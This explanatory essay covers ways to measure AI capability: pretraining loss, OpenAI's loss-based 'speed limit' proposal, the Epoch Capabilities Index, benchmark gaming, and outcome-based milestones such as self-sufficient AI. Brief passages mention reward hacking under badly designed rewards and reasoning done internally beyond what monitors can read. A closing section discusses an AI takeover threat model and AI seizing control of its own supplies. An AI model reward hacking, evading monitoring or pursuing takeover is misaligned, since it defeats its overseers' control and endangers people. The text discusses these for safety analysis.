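Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure the loss, developers run the model on text that they kept out of its training. If $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, the loss over $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

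With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. It is 2 bits when the model gives the right symbol a probability of 1/4, 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, and zero at a probability of 1. A confident mistake produces a large loss, about 20 bits if the right symbol had a probability of one in a million. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Researchers also use perplexity, which is $e^L$ when $L$ is in nats. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

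These bits are the same as the ones in a computer file. Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports each day: sun, cloud, rain or snow. If all four are equally likely, each report needs two binary digits, such as 00 for sun and 01 for cloud. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the station can send 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, which takes 1.75 digits on average. A thousand reports then take about 1,750 digits instead of 2,000, and a receiver with the same list of codes can recover every report.

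A language model can compress a book in much the same way, using a new set of probabilities for each token. With a good coding method, the compressed book takes up almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on it (not counting the model itself, which the receiver also needs). The better a model predicts, the smaller the file, so OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, treats "compressor" and "predictor" as synonyms.

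### Why prediction might require general ability

Text covers nearly every subject, so a system that predicts all of it well needs to know a lot. To predict what follows "347 × 28 =", it has to multiply. To predict the next move in the record of a chess game, it has to understand something about chess, and perhaps also how good the two players are. Memorising the training text doesn't help much, because developers measure loss on text the model hasn't seen.

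According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, the GPT-4.5 team argued that if a model predicts unseen data well, it must have discovered some structure in the world, and that the same structure should help with other tasks. The idea goes back to Solomonoff induction, the theoretical prediction method that AIXI uses to learn about its environment.

Pachocki's evidence is the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2, which set records for perplexity in its time, could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. Measured on the data that OpenAI now uses, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively step by step. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it the company's collection of open mathematical problems. During pretraining,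 OpenAI's researchers trained these models only to predict text, and the abilities appeared without separate training for each one.

This pattern is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in mathematics came from better prediction. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that nearly everything about AI models has been improving at the same time, so loss would fall as ability rose even if something else caused much of the progress.

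A model can also gain an important ability while its average loss barely changes, so a developer looking at the average would hardly notice. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a model that used to give the right answer a probability of 1% learns to do these calculations perfectly. Its loss on each answer falls by about 4.6 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.00046. That is about 1/500 of the difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that did so well at mathematics.

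### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 nats means the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 47%.

Loss fell unevenly. thezvi notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then dropped quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

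The speed-up is surprising because researchers usually expect the opposite. In a standard scaling law, loss depends on training computation $C$ as

$$L = E + aC^{-b}$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Suppose that $L - E$ is 0.4 and that each tenfold increase in computation removes 15% of it. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.06, the second by 0.051 and the third by about 0.043. If computation grows by the same factor every year, progress on loss should therefore slow down unless something else changes.

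The acceleration may have come from AI speeding up AI research. AI did make meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, but OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, and only a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, released a model that combined two years of research, and then used its spare computing capacity to scale up several times in a row. If that is right, OpenAI was catching up after a delay, and the slope since February is a poor basis for predicting 2027. gw doesn't claim to know that it is right, but considers it the default explanation.

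Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but can't rule it out. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The change matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. If a model using the first has a loss of 0.90 nats per token, its total loss on the text is 225 nats. If a model using the second has a loss of 1.05 nats per token, its total is 210. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

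Dividing by the number of bytes instead avoids this problem. In the example, the first model needs 0.32 bits per byte and the second 0.30. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that companies might have to report loss this way and would also need new shared test data. Microsoft could compare itself with OpenAI without either, because it uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use the same code. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan considers only the shapes of the two companies' curves comparable, not their heights, because Anthropic uses its own data and units.

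### Whose text?

Loss can be measured in bits, a unit that doesn't depend on human performance, and a model can keep improving on it after overtaking every person. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. A definition that required human-level prediction would therefore have been met before ChatGPT came out.

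But somebody still has to choose the text, and people wrote most of the text that exists. A model that predicts English novels well may be poor at predicting protein sequences or power station readings. The choice of text can also change how much progress a model appears to make. OpenAI warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and suggests using ordinary text to compare them with newer models. It reported results on its own code because its researchers rely on those numbers most. That choice makes sense for a company that wants to automate programming and AI research, but it makes the measure less general.

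A model can also predict what people wrote without being right. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove accuracy. If a magazine article begins "Scientists say we use only 10% of our", the best prediction is "brains", even though the claim is false, and a model that predicted the truth here would have a higher loss.

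A model trained on human text can still know more than the people who wrote it. The numbers in a table of laboratory results come from an instrument, so predicting them requires some chemistry, and no human had to know them beforehand. Learning to tell the myth in the magazine from the correction in the textbook also helps a model predict both. The model then needs some other training, or a good instruction, to give the textbook's answer.

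### Later training and tools

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving scientific problems this way. Pretraining loss doesn't measure these gains because it describes the model before reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

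| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

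These figures matter for Pachocki's main proposal, which is to use loss as a speed limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI did not name a first limit, but if it had been 0.89, developers could have built o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want. A company could also easily evade a limit on loss, for example by moving some of its training data from pretraining to a later stage.

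Pachocki answers the general objection by arguing that later training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. OpenAI accepts that step-by-step reasoning has drastically increased what models can do without lowering their loss. But GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model to reason this way productively, which is why the company's researchers then trained models specifically to do it. If reinforcement learning works much better on a stronger base model, a low loss indicates how much ability a company could eventually get out of a model.

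Loss may be useful for safety for a related reason. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write down. Kaplan concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, so some of the danger that worries Pachocki depends on pretraining. Kaplan would still rather combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies.

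However, potential isn't enough to define capability. A hospital choosing between GPT-4o and o3 in 2025 would have learned nothing useful from two prediction losses that differed by 0.002.

### Equal drops, unequal gains

A fall of 0.1 in loss may mean a larger increase in ability at some points on the scale than at others. One reason is that no model can reach zero loss, because text contains some things nobody could predict, such as the name a programmer picks for a new file. OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss on its code could go, but expects smaller improvements in loss to mean larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum.

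If the floor on loss is 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the loss a model could avoid, and an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of it. If the floor is 0.2, the same two falls remove 10% and 14%. METR's estimate that loss is falling seven times faster therefore doesn't mean capability is growing seven times faster. The true figure could be higher or lower. During the years when loss hardly moved, models such as o1 and o3 also improved a great deal for reasons other than lower loss.

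A loss value also doesn't specify which abilities a model has. Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. We could infer a lot about such a model's abilities from its loss if a similar model had already been built, but none has.

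Loss therefore provides no threshold for AGI. Defining AGI as starting at a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code would give an exact test that involves no human scores. But the only reason to choose 0.70 over 0.65 would be what models could do at each level, which researchers would have to measure with other tests.

### Prediction and action

A good prediction is worth little to someone who can't use it. Suppose two gamblers know that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a casino offers them even money on it. Each starts with $1,000 and bets on heads 100 times, winning 60. The first gambler always bets 20% of her money and ends with about $7,500. The second always bets 60% and ends with 21 cents. Their predictions were identical, so a measure of prediction accuracy would give them the same score.

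Chen proposes a way to include this difference. He used Carnap's tests to compare six kinds of definition of intelligence, from IQ tests to learning efficiency. He found that definitions based on prediction explain a lot and that researchers can test them on both people and machines, but that they don't explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. His "Extended Predictive Hypothesis" therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, which he calls gainability. He also separates predictions that a system makes spontaneously from those it makes in reaction to something, and uses the distinction to account for creativity and planning.

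The addition addresses a gap in pretraining loss. Developers measure loss on finished text, so nothing the model predicts can change what comes next. An agent that repairs a computer network changes the situation it has to deal with. If it deletes the wrong file in the third step, the situation in the fourth may not resemble anything in its training data. It also has to predict what *would* happen if it restarted a server, and records of past restarts may be a poor guide, because people usually had a reason to restart those servers.

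Chen's definition is harder to apply than loss, though. Accuracy and gainability are separate quantities, and a single ranking needs a rule for combining them. The second gambler predicts perfectly but gains nothing, while a third who put the chance of heads at 55% and bet cautiously would have made money. Gainability also depends on a system's resources, since a model that predicts a fall in share prices can't profit from it without a trading account. Chen avoids part of this problem by comparing people with AI agents that already have senses and a means of acting, so a missing body doesn't count against a machine.

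It is also unclear what counts as a benefit. For an animal, food and survival are obvious candidates. When a language model finds an error in a tax return, the taxpayer benefits and the model gains nothing. People would have to decide which results were beneficial before measuring how well the model achieved them.

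## Can a capability scale be built from AI test results alone?

Prediction loss doesn't show what a model can do, so developers still have to test the model. If many models take many benchmarks, a statistician can build a scale from the scores alone, estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is without having people take the tests. The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kaplan used a version of it to compare OpenAI's models with their losses.

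A single benchmark can't serve as the scale for long. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable, and two very strong models can both score close to 100% on an easy benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 38 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, where most of them work, uses the same approach for the ECI.

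### Item response theory

Suppose one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. The percentages don't show who is better. For such cases, education researchers developed item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and test difficulty together from the scores.

In the version that Ho and colleagues use, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

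$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is its steepness, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. For example, two models with capabilities of 1 and 2 would get these scores on an easy test and a hard one:

| | Easy test ($D = 0$, $a = 1$) | Hard test ($D = 2$, $a = 2$) |
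|---|---|---|
| Model with $C = 1$ | 73% | 12% |
| Model with $C = 2$ | 88% | 50% |

The models are one unit apart in both columns, but their scores differ by 15 percentage points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only if their capability is close to its difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, ARC-AGI (the original puzzle benchmark in the ARC series) is about as difficult as WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) but much steeper. A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

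### Linking models that never took the same test

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer has to find the values that best fit the scores. This works only if some models have taken more than one of the tests.

The same two tests can show how. Suppose we know only the scores, and we use the easy test as a starting point by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. If $s$ is a score, the formula can be turned round to give

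$$\ln\frac{s}{1 - s} = a(C - D)$$

A score of 73% makes the left side 1, and a score of 88% makes it 2, so the two models have capabilities of 1 and 2. Their scores on the hard test, 12% and 50%, make the left side −2 and 0, so the hard test must satisfy $a(1 - D) = -2$ and $a(2 - D) = 0$. The only solution is $D = 2$ and $a = 2$.

Suppose a third model took only the hard test and scored 88%. Its capability must be 3. A fourth model took only the easy test and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. These two models have no test in common, but we can still tell that they are three units apart. We can also predict that the third model would score about 95% on the easy test and that the fourth would score about 2% on the hard one.

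Real scores are noisy, so no set of values fits them all exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, and about four-fifths of the possible combinations of model and benchmark were missing. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then used a computer to find the values that minimised the squared errors, which took a few seconds. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation in scores on average.

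Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, because question-by-question results often aren't available. One drawback is that a benchmark would count twice if its designers published it as two halves.

The ECI has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch corrects scores for lucky guesses and for known errors in the benchmarks. Such errors can be common. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had them. If a model has several scores on a benchmark because testers used different settings, such as more or less reasoning, Epoch takes the highest. The ECI is therefore meant to describe a model's best performance, and it doesn't record the resources used to achieve it.

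### The general factor in AI scores

A single number can summarise a model only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found such a pattern in people's test scores and proposed that one general factor, which he called *g*, explained it.

Researchers often measure the strength of a general factor by the share of the variation in scores that one number can explain. If each of $k$ tests has the same correlation $r$ with every other, the share for the best single weighted total is

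$$\frac{1 + (k - 1)r}{k}$$

With five uncorrelated tests ($r = 0$), one number can explain only 20% of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests correlates at $r = 0.5$, it can explain 60%, and at $r = 0.9$ it can explain 92%.

The early studies covered models much weaker than today's. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a 2023 analysis of 29 models found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies until 591 were left, and compared the models' scores on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, whereas in people it is usually 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

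The stronger factor doesn't necessarily mean that models are more general than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests covered a narrower range than a full intelligence test and included no spatial tasks. Many of the tests also had hundreds of questions, so luck affected the scores less than it does in a test short enough for a person to finish. The general factor alone didn't fit the scores well, so Ilić and Gignac had to add a separate factor for knowledge and reading.

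In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that three numbers per model explained about 97% of the variation in test results. The first was close to an average of all the tests, the second was weighted towards mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within a family of similar models, these numbers rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

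Studies of newer models also find a general factor, but their estimates of its size differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch found only about half in the data behind the ECI, which covered many more kinds of task. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how similar the benchmarks are and how widely the models vary.

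Krakauer also found a change over time. On four benchmarks, one number explained 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. This might mean that models have become more specialised, but Krakauer treats the result as provisional, and four models are far too few to tell. With only four, one number would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

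Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warn that such rankings contain a lot of noise. But not everything the general factor misses is noise. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second-largest pattern gave high values to models that were good at operating computers but bad at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on AI agents at the time. ECI alone would have been a poor guide for a company choosing a model to analyse security footage.

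### Shared ability or shared training?

Scores on different tests can rise together even if no single ability causes them to. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Similarly, AI models went from being bad at nearly everything in 2019 to being good at many things in 2025, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers both years. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures.

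Krakauer gives two more explanations, that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and that they work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch's analyst distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on very different tasks, so developers can improve everything by raising it. In a contingent world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want everything and developers can afford to provide it.

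Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but scores on new kinds of task might differ. Suppose pupils at one school do better at both French and chemistry than pupils at another. If they are better at learning in general, they will probably also learn sailing faster. If their school just has better French and chemistry teachers, we have no reason to expect this. Epoch's analyst takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make Claude models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

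A better test would be to see whether the ECI predicts scores on a very unusual benchmark. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

For some purposes, the explanation doesn't matter. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause of good performance, and a summary can be useful without being a cause. A city's average temperature helps people decide what to wear, although it doesn't cause the temperature on any particular street. But if "general capability" means being able to do things nobody specifically trained the system to do, a high ECI shows it only in a world that is at least partly deep.

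The general factor also describes the models in the sample and may not fit other test-takers. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Many language models have done well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single order of difficulty would fit both them and people. The ECI avoids this problem because it doesn't include people.

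### Rating what each task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues object that factors and item response scales depend on which models and benchmarks are in the sample. They prefer to rate the questions directly, and wrote 18 rubrics that each rate one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven are about mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are about areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

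For example, solving a puzzle might require working out how A relates to E from statements about which As are Bs, which Bs are Cs and so on. The puzzle could be rated 4 for logical reasoning but 0 for understanding other minds. A story about someone's false belief could get the opposite ratings.

Rating 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by hand would have taken too long, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics. They gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

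Unlike an average score, this figure doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would lower Llama's average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding a new model to the study wouldn't change that ability figure either, whereas every ECI value can shift slightly when Epoch adds data.

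The ratings also help explain failures. If a question requires logical reasoning at level 4 and a model's ability is at level 2, the model will probably fail, and its developers will know why. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. On new kinds of task and new benchmarks, it predicted more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

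However, people still set the levels. Researchers wrote the rubrics and chose three example questions for each level. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against the consensus of five people, and agreement averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Some rubrics refer to people directly. The rubric for the amount of work uses the logarithm of the time a fully competent human would need, and the rubric for everyday knowledge covers what most people in a society pick up from daily life.

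This depends less on people than METR's time horizons do, because nobody has to attempt the tasks. A question could rate 7 even if no human could answer it. But someone would have to write a description of level 7 and decide how much harder than level 6 it should be.

### The arbitrary units problem

The ECI gets its scale from the statistical fit, but the fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. As with Elo ratings, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either.

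The zero point and unit size are therefore conventions, and choosing them is no more of a problem than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave the old benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

It is more of a problem that the scale can also be bent. Let $S = e^C$ be a new measure of capability and $T = e^D$ a new measure of difficulty. Then

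$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (T/S)^a}$$

The two scales predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result can show which scale is right. But progress can look very different on each. If a company's best model has capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the original scale in four successive years, its progress is linear. On the new scale, the values are 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, so its progress is exponential.

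METR's time horizon is a real example of the bent scale. The curve that METR fits to its results has the same form as the right-hand side of this equation, with the human time for a task in place of $T$ and the model's horizon in place of $S$. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures and found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly

$$e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, which multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. The same improvement may look steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons.

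Earthquakes also have two such scales, magnitude and energy. The steps from magnitude 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equal on the first scale, but each multiplies the energy released by about 32. Seismologists can say what each scale measures because energy is a physical quantity. Nobody has found a similar quantity behind benchmark scores.

Epoch says the ECI is linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It says other things people care about, such as time horizons, may not be linear in ECI points. The formula gives a 10-point gain an exact meaning on each test. The gain multiplies the ratio of the points a model wins to the points it loses by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. Whether that is equally impressive at every level is a matter of opinion.

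The spacing also depends on which curve the statistician assumes. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. With the S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is as big a gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. With the straight line, the first gain is about three times as big as the second.

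Some conclusions don't depend on the scale's units. Stretching the scale doesn't change which model ranks highest or what scores are predicted. We can also still compare how much computation a new model and an old one needed to reach the same capability. Claims about the speed of progress are less secure because they depend on the scale's spacing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore has to rely on the spacing of the ECI when it looks for acceleration in that index.

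### Who chooses the benchmarks?

Models' scores determine the ECI's unit, but people choose which tasks it covers. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. Its list includes chess puzzles, hard mathematics and many programming tests. Some of the ECI's data also comes from comparisons with professionals' work, because the list includes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

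The choice of tests affects which systems look capable. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. AlphaFold can't get an ECI because it predicts the shapes of proteins and can't attempt most of the tests.

To see how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, each time removing a random set of benchmarks. The median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But removing benchmarks can't show whether the full collection leaves out an ability, such as keeping a difficult client happy for six months.

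### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks matter and can train their models to do well on them. They can also publish only their best results. Epoch reduces the effect of this selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and taking other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish poor results as well as good ones.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of both. They split recent benchmarks by whether a major developer had published a score on them, and estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. If developers had trained narrowly for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks with published scores. The models did, but only by 0.12 units, less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result could easily be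 due to chance.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and models released before late 2025. Epoch also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. The comparison can detect only a difference between the two groups. Training a model on exercises resembling all 19 benchmarks would raise both estimates and might not change the gap between them.

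## Can capability be defined by what AI achieves in the world and at what cost?

Developers can train a model to do well on known benchmarks, so a high score may not mean much outside the test. Outcome-based definitions instead start from what AI achieves in the world. Some refer to enormous outcomes, such as a new industrial revolution or machines that could outlive humanity. Others refer to small ones, such as finding a flaw in a program, where one can also ask how much success costs.

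### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, wanted a name for AI that would affect very many people very deeply, whether or not it resembled a human mind. Open Philanthropy stressed that this is a far larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

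A transformative AI might lack many human abilities. It might only speed up one very important science or make it cheap to watch everybody all the time.

Karnofsky thought this definition left a lot to judgement and added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It can do all the work human scientists would do, without their help, to develop a technology that drives a transition of that size. It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. Or it can itself be the technology that drives the transition, as AI weapons or surveillance might be. The first two ways again compare AI with human scientists and workers. But because the second uses jobs from 2016, AI can't fail it merely by making work cheaper, as it could under OpenAI's charter.

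*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found that people used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, and it proposed three levels of transformative change.

| Level | What AI could change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity |
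| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, enough to alter measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try. Abolishing electricity now would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it.

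All these definitions have to specify whether AI must *cause* the change or only be *able* to cause it. Karnofsky's short definition requires the change to happen, so any verdict comes too late to serve as a warning. Britain's industrial revolution lasted about a century, and historians still disagree about how much of it to credit to the steam engine. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require only the potential for change, which allows an earlier verdict, but judging what a system could do before it has done it requires some other measure of capability.

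A technology's effects also depend on more than the technology itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that whether surveillance permanently weakens dissent depends more on politics than on technical progress, and that inventions like electricity often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions have been made. The same AI system can therefore have very different wider effects in two countries, just as it can replace different numbers of workers.

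Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt that we can rely on smaller changes to warn us of larger ones, since a radical innovation could have radical effects without having lesser ones first.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more concrete milestone, the self-sufficient AI population, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

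According to Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested defining AGI as AI that could keep civilisation going by itself if all humans disappeared and it had robot bodies. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure.

Just keeping the AI population running would be difficult. Suppose it starts with a million chips and 5% of them fail each year. If it can't make new ones, half will be gone in less than 14 years. To replace them, it has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers with some of the most complicated machines ever built, all while keeping the power on. At first it could make more copies of itself by writing more efficient software, but that would eventually stop helping. Cotra expects continued growth to require new science, because the population would run out of its usual materials and sources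 of power.

Cotra preferred this milestone to AGI partly because some people were already saying that Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI, and Cotra thought that phrases in definitions of AGI, such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", were too easy to interpret in different ways. It is easier to picture a world in which the people are dead and the machines are still building power stations. The milestone also reveals disagreements that the word AGI hides. Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten, and expected many people who believe we already have AGI to find that absurd.

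Cotra focused on self-sufficiency mainly because of a professional interest in whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, because nobody would be left to maintain the power grid. Such a catastrophe would therefore make sense from the AI's point of view only if it were already self-sufficient. Until then, one warning sign would be an AI system trying to gain control of its own supplies.

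The most obvious objection is that self-sufficiency depends on how many robots people have built as well as on what the AI can do. The same AI might be self-sufficient in a world with automated mines and chip factories but not in an otherwise identical world without them. Cotra concedes this but considers it an advantage. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, Cotra expects companies to automate those steps quickly, with regulation and habit delaying them by at most a couple of years. Someone who expects a 30-year delay has a real disagreement with Cotra about the future, which would show in their forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient. This makes self-sufficiency useful for forecasting, but it works less well as a definition of capability because a shortage of robots would make the AI look less able than it is.

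Buterin's version partly avoids this by giving the AI robot bodies, but one would still have to specify how many, and whether the AI also inherits working factories. Hardware would also affect the result, because a system that runs on simple chips would survive much more easily than an equally capable one that needs the most advanced chips.

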